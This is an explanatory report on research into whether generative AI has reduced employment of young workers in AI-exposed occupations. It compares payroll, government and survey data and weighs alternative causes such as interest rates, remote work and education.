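Richardson reports in *Canaries Dashboard* that in July 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds was 3% lower than a year earlier in highly exposed jobs and flat in the least exposed jobs. July was the 34th month in a row in which the exposed group's employment was down from a year earlier. The 3-point gap is smaller than the average since ChatGPT's release, which was nearly 6 points a year in the Lab's June note, but one month is not enough to establish a slowdown. Richardson reported that June employment in highly exposed jobs across all ages was 0.2% lower than a year earlier, and in July it was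 0.1% higher than a year earlier.

The dashboard also separates women from men. Since November 2022, young women's employment in the most exposed occupations has fallen by 4.5% a year and young men's by 2.5%. Young women's employment has also grown more slowly in the least exposed occupations, at 1.3% a year compared with 2.7% for young men. The gap between the most and least exposed occupations is therefore similar for women (5.8 percentage points) and men (5.2), which suggests that AI is not hitting women much harder within the same kind of work. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab attributes AI-related differences mainly to the jobs that women hold, since 44% of women in the sample work in the most exposed fifth of occupations, compared with 32% of men.

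Comparisons over time need care because the five-year window moves forward each month. Companies enter the sample when they reach five years of records and leave it when they close or change payroll provider, so figures for earlier months can change. From November 2027, a five-year window will no longer include November 2022, the dashboard's baseline month. The Lab plans to use a larger, reweighted sample in future versions.

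### Choices when using payroll data

Measured changes in total employment depend heavily on whether the set of companies is held fixed. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment rose by 6.3% in the study's fixed set but fell by 3.7% when the researchers let companies enter and leave. National payrolls rose by 3.1%. A changing sample includes new and failing companies, but it also shows a loss of 500 jobs when a company with 500 employees switches to another payroll provider. Neither sample is a good guide to the national total. The gap between young people in jobs more and less exposed to AI is similar in both samples, so it is a more reliable result than the change in total employment.

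The size of the fall depends on how the study handles missing job titles. In the main version, which fills gaps using both earlier and later titles, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth was 12% below its November 2022 level by June 2026. The fall is 8% if every record without a title is dropped, and 7% if gaps are filled only from earlier titles. All three versions show the same pattern, but using later titles could exaggerate recent declines, because they can fill a gap in someone's 2022 record, while someone hired in June 2026 has no later record to use. If titles are missing equally often in every occupation, comparing exposed jobs with others largely removes this problem.

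Leaving out part-time workers makes headcounts easier to compare, but it hides one form of underemployment. If an employer cuts a translator from 40 hours a week to 20, she can drop out of a full-time sample while still working for the same company. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found similar results when they included part-time and temporary workers. This supports their main finding, but counting the translator as an employee still doesn't measure her lost hours. Researchers who want to measure underemployment need paid hours or total earnings as well as the number of employees.

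Payroll data omit people who are never on a payroll, however the sample is chosen. A freelance illustrator is missing both before and after she loses her clients, and a graduate who has never found a job is missing too. Someone who leaves an ADP client disappears from the data, which don't show whether she has moved to a better employer, gone back to university or started delivering meals.

Other private records could follow some of these people for longer. ADP Research's *Private canaries* (2026) describes a paper that supplemented official statistics with payroll data from ADP, income and hiring data from Vanguard, and current-account transactions from JPMorganChase. Bank records could show whether someone who left a payroll had new wages or platform income, but researchers would still need to know that person's former occupation.

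## Using government records of hiring

Researchers can use government wage records to follow people after they leave ADP's client companies, because nearly every employer has to report what it pays each employee. If the copywriter moves from her agency to a shop, both employers report her wages, and researchers can link the two reports.

### From wage filings to hires and separations

Every quarter, US employers tell their state how much they paid each employee, mainly so the state can run unemployment insurance. The Census Bureau combines these filings with workers' ages and publishes totals by state and industry as the Quarterly Workforce Indicators (QWI). The Bureau infers hires and separations from the quarters in which an employer paid each person. The table shows how the Bureau would count four people at the copywriting agency between April and June.

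| Person | Paid January–March | Paid April–June | Paid July–September | Count for April–June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editor | Yes | Yes | Yes | Employed throughout |
| Junior writer | No | Yes | Yes | A hire who was still there at the end of the quarter |
| Designer | Yes | Yes | No | A separation from an existing job |
| Temp | No | Yes | No | A hire and a separation, but not employed at either end of the quarter |

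The QWI cover the small and new companies that the ADP sample mostly misses. They leave out the self-employed, and they do not show why workers left their jobs or what their occupations were. Because occupations are missing, researchers give each industry the average exposure score of its workers' occupations. A copywriter at a car manufacturer therefore counts as working in a less exposed industry, and a cleaner on a law firm's payroll counts as working in a highly exposed one.

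The figures also arrive late. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, used the release from the third quarter of 2026, which ended with data for the fourth quarter of 2025, so the newest figures were at least six months old. Counts of hires who stay take a quarter longer because the Bureau needs the next filing to see who stayed.

### The fall in young people's hiring

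*You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026), a Census Bureau working paper, treats each industry in each state as a separate group and ranks the groups by AI exposure. In the most exposed fifth, hires of 22- to 24-year-olds fell as soon as ChatGPT appeared and stayed low. Their employment there fell by 12% over the next ten quarters, after statistical adjustment, while it held steady in less exposed industries. Tucker attributes the loss mainly to weaker hiring. A handful of sectors dominate the most exposed fifth, but higher exposure went with weaker youth employment in most sectors.

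The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) considers these data broadly consistent with the ADP results by age and industry. The data also make it less likely that the ADP results only reflect young people moving from established companies to small or new ones in the same industries, because the QWI would have counted them there. Young people could still have moved to other industries.

The speed of the fall is harder to explain. ChatGPT took several months to come into wide use, so AI can hardly have been doing much work when hiring first dropped. Employers may have cut back in anticipation, or something else may have changed around the same time. Some of Tucker's comparisons with older workers also show trends shifting around the start of the pandemic, and Tucker estimates that interest rates could explain up to a quarter of the relative fall in employment. But when ChatGPT was released, hiring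 of younger workers to replace people who had left fell abruptly relative to that of older workers in the same industries.

The fall appears later in the monthly household survey, which does record occupation. Meng and Chen compared 22- to 25-year-olds with 30- to 49-year-olds and found that young people's employment in the most exposed occupations had fallen only about 2%, relative to other occupations, between ChatGPT's release and June 2025. From July 2025 to September 2026 the loss was about 12%. The survey is too noisy to reliably detect an early loss smaller than about 11%, so it does not contradict Tucker. It also provides little support, because the later loss shrinks to 2% when every combination of occupation, state and month has equal weight.

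Policy Gradients' *The Bottom Rung* describes a study that found essentially the opposite of job loss. The study compared the same industry in different states. Texan oil and gas companies, for example, rely more on coders and marketers than those in Oklahoma do. The local industries more exposed to AI had made gains. This design removes the effects of anything that hits a whole industry nationally, such as a slump in technology, which is an advantage over comparing software with restaurants. It is less useful if AI affects an industry in every state alike. If the gains include workers of all ages, they could also hide a fall among the youngest.

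### Why the hiring rate recovered

Tucker found that the hiring rate in the most exposed industries had largely recovered by early 2025, because there were fewer workers. The rate is the number of hires divided by the number of workers, so it can rise even when hiring doesn't.

Suppose an industry has 100 young workers, loses 30% of them each year and hires 30 a year. It then permanently cuts hiring to 20 a year.

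| | Workers at start of year | Hires | Separations | Hiring rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 100 | 30 | 30 | 30% |
| Year 1 | 100 | 20 | 30 | 20% |
| Year 2 | 90 | 20 | 27 | 22% |
| Year 3 | 83 | 20 | 25 | 24% |
| Year 5 | 75 | 20 | 22 | 27% |
| Year 10 | 68 | 20 | 20 | 29% |
| Eventually | 67 | 20 | 20 | 30% |

Employment stops falling when hires equal separations, which happens at 20 / 0.30, or about 67 workers. The hiring rate is then back at 30%, although a third of the jobs are gone and employers hire ten fewer people a year than before. The hiring rate ends up equal to the separation rate whatever the new number of hires.

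The number of separations also falls from 30 to 20, although each worker is as likely to leave as before. Someone who looked only at that number might wrongly conclude that employers had become keener to keep their staff.

The recovery is faster in a narrow age group, because people also leave it by getting older. If 60% of the group left each year for either reason, employment would be 84% of the way to its new level after two years, compared with 51% in the example. A lasting cut in hiring would therefore produce a rebound in the hiring rate of 22- to 24-year-olds within about two years.

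In Meng and Chen's reconstruction of Tucker's measures, the numbers of hires and separations fell much more than their rates. Between the year before ChatGPT's release and the year to March 2025, the number of young people whom exposed industries hired and still employed at the end of the quarter fell by 18% relative to other industries, while the rate of such hiring fell by only 6%. The number of separations from existing jobs fell by about 15%, and the separation rate by about 1%. Researchers looking for missing jobs should therefore check the number of hires and the level of employment before the rates.

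### Two ways of counting hires

How researchers count people like the agency's temp, who started and left within one quarter, also affects whether they attribute the fall to weak hiring or extra departures. She adds one hire and one separation if they count every hire, but neither if they count only hires who were still there at the end of the quarter.

Meng and Chen calculated how much hires and separations each contributed to the change in young people's employment in exposed industries, relative to other industries and to 35- to 44-year-olds. When they counted everyone, weaker hiring accounted for only about a fifth of the net loss and separations for the rest. When they left out people who came and went within a quarter, the net loss was the same, but weaker hiring accounted for about three-fifths of it.

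The second method is better for finding missing entry-level jobs, because three weeks of work is too short to count as the start of a graduate's career. But being on the payroll at the end of a quarter is weak evidence of a lasting job, since someone who starts on 28 June meets that condition within three days. Neither method can separate first jobs from later ones, so a 24-year-old who changes employers counts as a hire just like one who has never worked.

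### Following graduates by degree subject

*Graduating into Disruption*, which found lower employment and earnings among new graduates from exposed majors, works around the missing occupation data differently. It scores each college major by the jobs its recent graduates used to take. If 60% of marketing graduates took jobs scoring 0.6 and 40% took jobs scoring 0.2, the major would score 0.44.

A graduate keeps her major's AI-exposure score whatever job she takes. Gioino (2026), in *College grads shut out of AI-exposed majors since 2022 are ending up*, reports that the affected graduates are moving into retail and food service. In the QWI, they appear only as extra young workers in less exposed industries.

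### Danish records that include AI use

Exposure scores show only where AI could matter. To find out who used it, Humlum and Vestergaard worked with Statistics Denmark to survey people in 11 highly exposed occupations, including accountants, journalists and software developers (*Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, 2026). In the latest round, in late 2024, 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces responded. Humlum and Vestergaard linked the answers to monthly records of each person's occupation, hours and pay.

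AI use was already common. About 43% of the workers said their employer encouraged them to use chatbots. Where employers provided encouragement, training and an in-house chatbot, 28% of workers used a chatbot daily, compared with 7% where employers provided none of these.

Humlum and Vestergaard compared how users' and non-users' earnings and recorded hours changed after November 2022. They found no effect of chatbots on either and could rule out average effects larger than 2% in either direction. Users whose employers encouraged chatbot use earned about 9% more than similar non-users without such encouragement, and other users earned about 4% more, but those gaps already existed before November 2022. Users were somewhat more likely to have changed occupation, often to a better-paid one.

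Employment of young people in occupations exposed to AI fell in Denmark, as in the United States. But it fell no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at those that did not, and hires and separations did not differ either. This is some of the best evidence against the idea that employers who adopt AI stop hiring beginners. Hiring and firing cost about as little in Denmark as in the United States, so strict employment law is not an obvious explanation for the result.

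The comparison has two weaknesses for measuring displacement. Everyone in the 2024 survey was working in one of the 11 occupations that June, so the results on pay largely miss people who had already lost such a job or never found one. The workplace results cover former staff too, but they measure only differences between workplaces. If every Danish translation agency halved its intake of trainees because clients had started using chatbots, agencies that encouraged AI would look no different from the others. Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge that employers who cut hiring in anticipation of AI would also bias their estimates towards zero. They argue that such wider effects have been small, partly because the 11 occupations' share of all hours and earnings in Denmark held steady at 20%.

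The Danish result conflicts with Hosseini and Lichtinger's finding that junior employment fell at American firms that adopted AI. The two studies define adoption differently. An American firm counted as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to build AI into its work, whereas a Danish workplace counted if its staff said it encouraged the use of chatbots. A company that recruits AI specialists may be planning much bigger changes than one that lets its accountants use ChatGPT. The Danish records also end in December 2024, before AI agents were in wide use.

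### France and Ireland

A 2026 study of permanent contracts in France by Palladino and colleagues, cited by Meng and Chen, also describes lower hiring of young workers in highly exposed jobs. Fewer of these workers' contracts were ending too, which can keep the number of employees steady even as hiring falls. If a company with 1,000 staff goes from 100 hires and 100 departures a year to 80 of each, it still has 1,000 staff but hires 20 fewer people a year.

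The French Treasury (DG Trésor) is more cautious. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) notes an apparent slowdown in young people's employment but concludes that studies cannot yet determine AI's total effect. An Irish government report, which Gizmodo quotes, also finds that employers have adjusted mainly through hiring and entry rather than by displacing existing staff.

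### The same pattern in earlier recessions

If young people in exposed industries always suffer when hiring weakens, the recent fall is less distinctive than it looks. Meng and Chen tested this by applying the same industry ranking to the 2001 and 2008–09 recessions and the years just after them. The table shows their results, converted to percentages, for the 21 states with data throughout.

| Change in employment | 2000 to early 2004 | 2007 to early 2011 | 2021–22 to late 2025 |
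|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22–24, exposed industries | −10% | −23% | −13% |
| Aged 22–24, other industries | +6% | −9% | +9% |
| Aged 35–44, exposed industries | −7% | −7% | +2% |
| Aged 35–44, other industries | −6% | −10% | +7% |
| **Relative loss for young people in exposed industries** | **−15%** | **−18%** | **−16%** |
| Share of the net loss from fewer lasting hires | 62% | 21% | 62% |

The relative loss was almost the same size in all three periods, although generative AI did not exist in the first two. A gap between young people in exposed industries and everyone else therefore does not by itself show that AI is the cause. Another possible explanation is that employers protect long-serving staff when they cut back, so young people lose out whatever the reason for the cuts. Meng and Chen cite Swedish research that examines this possibility.

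The recent period is still unusual in two ways. Older workers in exposed industries lost jobs in both recessions, but their employment has held up since 2022. There has also been no recession this time. Meng and Chen calculated the same relative change for 30 periods between 2004 and 2019 that avoided the 2008–09 downturn, and nearly all the results were between −8% and +9%, compared with the recent −16%.

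Another of their tests is less favourable to an AI explanation. They randomly shuffled which industries within each broad sector counted as exposed, and about 12% of the shuffles produced a change at least as large as the real one. Much of the fall may therefore have happened across whole sectors and have little to do with how exposed each industry within them is. This fits poorly with Tucker's finding that the pattern appears across most sectors, and industry data alone probably cannot resolve the conflict.

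The last row of the table suggests that the recent period resembles 2001 more than 2008–09, when departures accounted for most of the decline. These shares are imprecise, but they are consistent with young people failing to get hired rather than being pushed out of jobs.

### Few hires and few layoffs

Hiring has weakened well beyond the jobs that AI can do. According to EPI, monthly hires, averaged over a year, fell from 4.4% of jobs in spring 2022 to 3.3% in March 2026. Separations fell from 4.0% to 3.3%, largely because fewer people quit. Both rates are close to their levels in 2013 and 2014, when the economy was still recovering from the financial crisis. At the 2022 rate, employers would have made about 7 million hires in June 2026 instead of 5.3 million.

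In such a market, people with jobs are fairly safe, so layoffs and benefit claims stay low. But people looking for work, such as new graduates, have fewer openings, because each worker who decides not to quit leaves one less vacancy to fill.

EPI argues that young graduates are struggling mainly because of this general lack of movement, not because of AI. Hiring fell less in the industries where they tend to work than in others, and fell most in leisure and hospitality. The information sector lost 8.5% of its jobs between 2023 and 2026, but it employs only 2.3% of young graduates and had grown rapidly beforehand.

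The argument usefully corrects accounts that blame AI for every unsuccessful job application. But EPI's figures also show that employment in professional and business services, where 18.5% of young graduates work, fell by 1.8% over the same three years. The turnover survey behind the hiring rates doesn't record age or occupation, so an accounting firm's hiring rate stays the same if it hires two experienced accountants instead of two trainees. A general slowdown could explain why young people find it harder to get a job across all industries, but it does not easily explain why their employment fell by 12% in the most exposed industries and held steady in the rest.

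## Separating AI from other causes

Several events could have hurt young people in AI-exposed occupations since 2022, including a general slowdown in hiring. Occupations with high exposure scores are mostly office jobs. Many require a degree, many suit remote work, and many grew during the pandemic. Brookings says that tariffs and differences in reliance on immigrant workers could also explain why employment has diverged between occupations.

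Iscenko and Curto Millet found in *Looking for the Ladder* (2026) that about 38% of workers in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI are in information, finance, or professional and technical services, compared with less than 2% in the least exposed fifth. Anything that hurt those sectors after 2022 would therefore look much like an effect of AI.

### The basic comparison

Most studies compare exposed occupations with less exposed ones, before and after ChatGPT's release. Economists call this method difference-in-differences:

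estimated effect = change in exposed jobs − change in less exposed jobs

The 19% shortfall in the ADP payroll data arose because young people's employment fell 11% in exposed jobs and rose 10% in other jobs, a difference of 21 percentage points. That difference measures AI's effect only if employment in both groups would have changed by the same percentage without AI, which economists call the parallel-trends assumption. If high interest rates, for example, would have held growth in exposed jobs to 2% even without AI, then AI accounts for 13 of the 21 points and interest rates for the other 8.

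Nobody can observe what would have happened without AI, so researchers test the assumption indirectly. One way is to add controls, which in effect compare occupations that are similar in some other respect. The table shows how Brynjolfsson and colleagues' estimate for 22- to 25-year-olds changes with each control. The estimate compares employment growth in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations between November 2022 and June 2026, at companies with records since 2018. The intervals are calculated from the published standard errors.

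| Control | Gap (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | −25.0 to −10.8 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −25.8 to −9.8 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −24.2 to −6.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | −19.5 to +1.3 |
| All three | −8.0 | −19.2 to +3.2 |

### Interest rates

In March 2022, the Federal Reserve began its sharpest series of interest rate rises in four decades. Iscenko and Curto Millet, who both work for Google, found that job postings in the occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April of that year and then fell steeply, more than six months before ChatGPT appeared. Postings for these occupations had also dropped further than others in early 2020, when generative AI could not have been the reason.

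One argument is that a hiring freeze would reduce employment most in the youngest age group even if employers treated workers of all ages alike. If an occupation with 100 workers of each age from 22 to 65 hired and dismissed nobody for a year, the group aged 22 to 25 would shrink from 400 to 300, because the 25-year-olds would turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds would arrive. The group aged 26 to 30 would stay at 500, because as many people would age into it as out of it. If hiring slowed most in occupations exposed to AI, for whatever reason, young people's employment would fall most there too.

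Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested the interest rate explanation with existing estimates of how strongly employment in each occupation responds to rate changes. Jobs exposed to AI were less sensitive on average, partly because construction is very sensitive to interest rates but barely exposed to AI. Controlling for this sensitivity only reduced the gap from 17.9 points to 17.8.

The tiny change after controlling for interest rate sensitivity is weaker evidence against interest rates as a cause than it appears, because a control based on a poor measure of their effects cannot remove them. The sensitivity estimates come from rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflect industries that produce goods, so they may not capture how the 2022 increases affected software or consulting firms. They also do not distinguish younger workers from older ones.

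Tucker, who attributed at most a quarter of young people's relative employment loss to interest rates, reached a similar conclusion by studying industries instead of occupations. Industries exposed to AI were not unusually sensitive to unexpected changes in monetary policy, and Tucker found no evidence that these changes explain how quickly hiring fell.

The timing of the job losses does not fully fit either explanation, AI or interest rates. Almost half the decline among young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023, according to Iscenko and Curto Millet. OpenAI did not release the business version of ChatGPT until that August, so few companies could have reorganised their work around it. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) compared jobs within the same company and found that the decline became statistically significant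 only in 2024. They attribute the earlier losses at least partly to other causes. But the gap kept widening after interest rates had peaked and started to fall, which is hard to explain by interest rates alone.

### Deterioration before ChatGPT

*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, by Morgan Frank and his co-authors, presents the broadest evidence that the decline began before the chatbot's release. They calculated monthly unemployment claim rates by state for 22 broad occupational groups, dividing the number of people claiming benefits by the number employed. Claim rates are usually 20% to 80% lower in exposed groups, such as computing, than in less exposed ones, such as construction. The gap began to shrink in early 2022 and disappeared in some quarters between 2023 and 2025. The rise in claim rates among exposed groups levelled off after ChatGPT's release instead of speeding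 up.

Frank and colleagues then allowed exposed groups to respond differently to interest rates. The period after ChatGPT's release had appeared to have a large extra effect on claims in these groups, but the effect was no longer significant after this adjustment. However, interest rates were high for nearly all of that period, so the two causes are hard to separate. Claim rates were also unusually low in early 2022, and part of the later rise was a return to pre-pandemic levels.

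Few new graduates can claim benefits, so the researchers also examined online career profiles. They compared each graduating class's share of starters in the jobs most exposed to AI with its share of starters in all jobs. If a class accounts for 10% of all starters in a month but only 9% of starters in exposed jobs, it is 10% under-represented. The classes of 2021 and 2022 did worse on this measure than earlier classes had at the same stage, and the shortfall began before ChatGPT was released. Both classes were also under-represented in well-paid jobs, which suggests that they had trouble getting good jobs of many kinds.

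The third source is a collection of three million course syllabuses. Graduates whose courses had covered more of the tasks that AI can do found their first jobs slightly faster after ChatGPT's release, which Frank and colleagues consider hard to reconcile with AI making those skills less valuable. This argument is not very strong, because well-prepared graduates can win a larger share of jobs even as the number of jobs shrinks. The same analysis found that the extra pay associated with jobs more exposed to AI fell by about 70% for jobs that began after the release. This is consistent with AI reducing demand for the work, but a general slump in office hiring could have the same effect.

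Frank and colleagues mention two further causes that date from 2022. Technology companies were reversing their pandemic hiring, and a tax change made American firms spread their deductions for software development, including developers' pay, over five years. Neither explains the whole pattern, since Brynjolfsson and colleagues get similar results when they exclude computer occupations and only slightly smaller ones when they exclude technology firms. Crane and Soto (2026), two Federal Reserve economists, found that programmers' employment growth slowed sharply after ChatGPT's release and that weakness in the industries that employ them was not the reason. This points to something specific to programming, which could be AI or the tax change.

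### How much of the fall undid the pandemic boom

A pre-trend is a difference between the compared groups that was already growing before the supposed cause arrived. The ADP data contain a large pre-trend. Early in the pandemic, young people's employment grew much faster in the most exposed jobs than in the least exposed jobs, then declined relative to them.

| Date | Relative employment of young people in the most exposed jobs, compared with 2018–19 |
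|---|---|
| Mid-2020 | +13 points |
| November 2022 | About the same |
| June 2026 | −17 points |

Exposed jobs fell 30 points from their peak. The first 13 points undid the pandemic boom, and the other 17 took them below where they were before it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that a mere correction should have stopped in late 2022, when the boom had fully unwound. But the decline continued for more than three years.

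This is a good argument against a simple correction, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT changed anything. The relative position of exposed jobs fell by about 5.4 points a year between mid-2020 and November 2022 and by about 4.7 points a year afterwards, so the decline did not speed up. Someone who expected the earlier trend to continue would find no AI effect, while someone who expected it to stop at the 2018–19 level would have 17 points to explain. The second expectation is more reasonable if the earlier fall was only a correction, but the choice is much less clear if the fall also reflected a lasting change, such as the spread of remote work.

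### Remote work

Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, argue that remote work explains the fall in junior hiring better than AI does. Remote work makes beginners harder to supervise and slows their learning, so employers have less reason to hire them. In their model, the junior share of hiring is:

junior share = 1 / (1 + k × V_S / V_J)

V_S is the value to the firm of one more senior worker, V_J is the value of one more junior worker, and k compares how quickly the cost of recruiting each rises. If k is 1 and a senior is worth 1.5 times as much as a junior, juniors get 40% of new jobs. If remote work makes a senior worth twice as much as a junior, juniors' share falls to 33%.

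Lambert and Schindler tested the idea with 243 million new hires recorded in online career profiles and 407 million job postings from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. They measured each occupation's exposure to remote work as the share of its 2021–22 postings that offered remote work. Occupations rank very similarly on remote work and AI exposure, with a correlation of 0.77.

The table shows, in percentage points, how much the junior share of new hires changed between 2017–19 and 2023–25 for each standard deviation of exposure.

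| Exposure | Estimated separately | Estimated together |
|---|---|---|
| AI | −1.34 | −0.41 |
| Remote work | −1.69 | −1.42 |

AI exposure and the ability to work from home each seem to predict the fall when analyzed separately. When both are included in the same analysis, remote work keeps most of its estimated effect, while the estimated effect of AI shrinks by more than two-thirds. The joint estimate depends on the occupations where the two measures differ. Lawyers, for example, can often work from home but have relatively low AI exposure, while bank tellers cannot work from home but have relatively high exposure.

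Lambert and Schindler also compared firms with a similar mix of occupations and found that those advertising remote jobs in 2021–22 later shifted about 1 to 1.3 percentage points further away from junior hires and postings for people with little experience. Job ads are more direct evidence of remote work than an exposure score, though firms that offered it may have differed in other ways. Lambert and Schindler had no comparable record of which firms used AI.

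Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for the same remote-work measure, and their estimate fell only from 17.9 to 15.2 points. They also looked at jobs that people cannot do from home, such as teller, file clerk and receptionist, and found slower employment growth for young people in the more exposed occupations. Remote work is unlikely to explain that.

Applying Lambert and Schindler's method to the ADP records as closely as possible still showed that AI exposure predicted a fall in the junior share of hiring. The disagreement therefore seems to come from the data. One side uses online profiles and judges seniority mainly from job titles and work history, while the other uses payrolls and judges it by age. A 40-year-old who retrains as a junior analyst counts as a junior hire in the profile data but not in the payroll data. Neither dataset represents the whole workforce, so it is too early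 to say that either has settled the question.

Remote work and AI may also have acted together. In the Forked Lightning article *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, the economist David Deming proposes that remote work separated out junior tasks and made them machine-readable. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research showing that firms with remote work were later more likely to adopt generative AI. If remote work made it easier for AI to take over junior tasks, attributing a separate share of job displacement to each will be misleading.

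### Education

Education is the only control that greatly reduces the ADP estimate. Adding the share of workers in each occupation who have a degree cuts the gap from 17.9 to 9.1 points. In the larger sample of companies with records since 2021, it falls from 19.3 to 5.9 points and is no longer statistically significant.

The market for graduates may have weakened for reasons unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. Education would then be a confounder, meaning a separate cause that is correlated with AI exposure, and the smaller estimate, which controls for education, would be better. But AI may be best at the written, formal knowledge that universities teach, so that having many graduates is part of what makes an occupation vulnerable. In that case, controlling for education would remove some of AI's effect, and the larger estimate would be closer to the truth.

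The data provide some support for each view. In occupations where more than 70% of workers have degrees, young people's employment fell overall, with little difference between more and less exposed jobs, which fits a general slump in graduate hiring. Where fewer than 30% have degrees, young people's employment fell in the most exposed jobs and grew in the least exposed, and workers up to age 30 showed a similar split. A slump in graduate hiring cannot easily explain this. EPI argues for a general hiring slump, noting that unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees.

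The overlap between education and exposure makes the dispute hard to resolve. Graduates make up no more than 35% of workers in any occupation in the least exposed fifth, so the data contain no highly educated occupations with very low AI exposure for comparison. Brynjolfsson and colleagues sensibly treat the estimates with and without the control as the two ends of a range.

### Automating and complementary uses

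A more demanding test is whether jobs disappear where people use AI to do the work for them but not where they use it to help. Interest rates and remote work would not obviously cause this difference. Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured it using Anthropic's records of how people use Claude. They included automating, complementary and total use in the same regression.

For 22- to 25-year-olds, employment fell by about 10% for each additional standard deviation of automating use. The other two measures had no significant effect. The fall was about 4% for workers aged 26 to 30 and close to zero for those over 40. Complementary use was associated with employment growth of about 2% among workers aged 41 to 49. Usage data from late 2025 and early 2026 gave similar results.

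This is the ADP study's best evidence that AI itself is involved, but the regression doesn't control for education or remote work, so automating use could still be a proxy for some other feature of those jobs. The usage records also date from 2025 and 2026, after much of the decline, so the cause could be reversed. A firm that had stopped hiring juniors for financial reasons might have given their tasks to Claude afterwards, which would produce the same correlation.

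### Firms that adopt AI

Exposure scores are the same for every firm that employs a given occupation, whether or not the firm uses AI. Comparing firms that adopted AI with other firms avoids that problem. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not make this comparison because ADP hides its clients' identities. Studies that have made it disagree. Hosseini and Lichtinger found that junior employment fell by about 9% at adopters relative to other firms, but Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026), in *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, found that it rose.

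Kharazian and Stevens work for Ramp, which processes card and bill payments for businesses, and Simon works for Revelio Labs. They linked Ramp's payment records to Revelio's career profiles for 21,559 American firms. They counted a firm as an adopter from the first of three consecutive months in which it spent at least $100 on AI products. In the two years after adoption, the third of adopters that spent the most per employee increased total employment by about 10% and entry-level employment by 12%, relative to similar firms that adopted later. Total employment at the other adopters did not change significantly.

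These gains may not be an effect of AI, because the firms in the Ramp data that adopted it were already larger, more technical and faster-growing. If a start-up would have grown by 15% without AI but grows by only 12% with it, AI has reduced its hiring. Comparing the start-up with an insurer that grew by 5% without AI would still show a 7-point gain.

Kharazian and colleagues reduce this problem by comparing adopters with firms that bought AI later, which resemble them more closely. They cannot remove it, because a firm may start paying for AI just when it has raised money and plans to expand. The opposite bias is also possible. A company under pressure to cut costs might recruit AI specialists, as Hosseini and Lichtinger's adopters did, while hiring fewer graduates.

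Individual workers also choose whether to use AI, and *Who Uses AI (and How)?* suggests that this choice depends on personality, education, experience and skill. Experiments that give AI to randomly chosen workers avoid this self-selection, but they measure what happens when people use it for a set task, not whether their employer later hires fewer graduates.

Even if firms adopted AI at random, comparing adopters with non-adopters could hide job losses. If a copywriting agency that uses AI wins clients from a rival that doesn't, it might hire 10 people while the rival dismisses 12. The comparison would make AI appear to increase employment, although the two firms together have lost two jobs. Measuring the net loss requires data on all the firms in a market, including those that close.

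## Working out what a finding of no effect rules out

Several studies have found no clear sign of job losses in AI-exposed occupations. Economists call this a null result, meaning an estimate they cannot distinguish from zero. How reassuring it is depends on the margin of error. Suppose two studies estimate that AI has changed employment in exposed occupations by 0%. One has a 95% confidence interval from −1% to +1%, and the other from −8% to +8%. Both would report no significant effect, but only the first rules out a 5% loss.

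A study's statistical power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect is real. A study with low power will usually find no effect, whether or not there is one.

### What the household survey can detect

The CPS has little power to detect anything short of a large national shock. A monthly change in total employment must reach about 650,000 to be statistically significant. In October 2026 its estimate of total employment rose by 463,000, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics still described the share of adults in work as little changed.

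Even a true loss of 650,000 would go undetected about half the time, because sampling error is as likely to shrink the measured loss as to enlarge it. The Bureau's threshold uses 90% confidence, which implies a standard error of about 395,000. To have an 80% chance of being detected, a common target in research, a loss would have to reach about 980,000 in a single month, or 0.6% of employment.

The losses that researchers suspect are much smaller. Tyler Atkinson, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, calculated in January 2026 that the national unemployment rate would have risen by only 0.1 percentage points since November 2022 if the whole fall in employment among young workers in the most exposed occupations had turned into unemployment.

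Effects on narrow groups are even harder to detect. Suppose the survey would include 40 software developers aged 22 to 25 in an average month. By chance alone, the number in any month could easily range from 28 to 52. If a fifth of their jobs disappeared, the average would drop to 32, well inside that range. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could measure a 19% gap for this age group because ADP's payroll records cover millions of workers.

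The margin of error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size. Cutting it from about 31% to 10% in this example would require a sample of around 380 young developers a month. Pooling several months helps less than surveying new people would, because many of the same people appear in consecutive months.

Missing responses widen the margin of error further. In January 2026, only 64.3% of the roughly 60,000 eligible households took part, or about 38,600, which makes the margin about 25% larger than it would be with a full response. The Bureau of Labor Statistics called that response rate below average and linked it to severe winter weather, although rates had already been falling for years.

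Non-response can also bias the results, and a larger sample does not fix this. If 4% of the labour force were unemployed in households that responded but 6% in those that didn't, the survey would show 4.0% when the true rate was 4.7%. The Bureau weights the answers to match the population on characteristics such as age and sex, but people who have just lost a job may still be harder to reach than others of the same age.

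Because the shutdown stopped the October 2025 survey, researchers who follow people from month to month cannot compare September with October or October with November.

### The main null results

The Budget Lab at Yale University has published some of the best-known null results. In October 2025, the lab and Brookings examined how the mix of occupations had changed in the 33 months since ChatGPT's release. Large-scale automation by AI should have reduced the share of people working in the jobs most at risk, but the mix was broadly stable. They also found no pattern of rising AI exposure among jobless people, according to NewsNation's *Has the AI apocalypse arrived?* The lab's update of 14 October 2026 again found no connection between its measures of AI use and either employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

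The lab also uses synthetic difference-in-differences, as does *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025). This method compares exposed occupations with a weighted average of less exposed ones, rather than with all other occupations. Researchers choose the weights so that employment in the two groups moved in parallel before ChatGPT.

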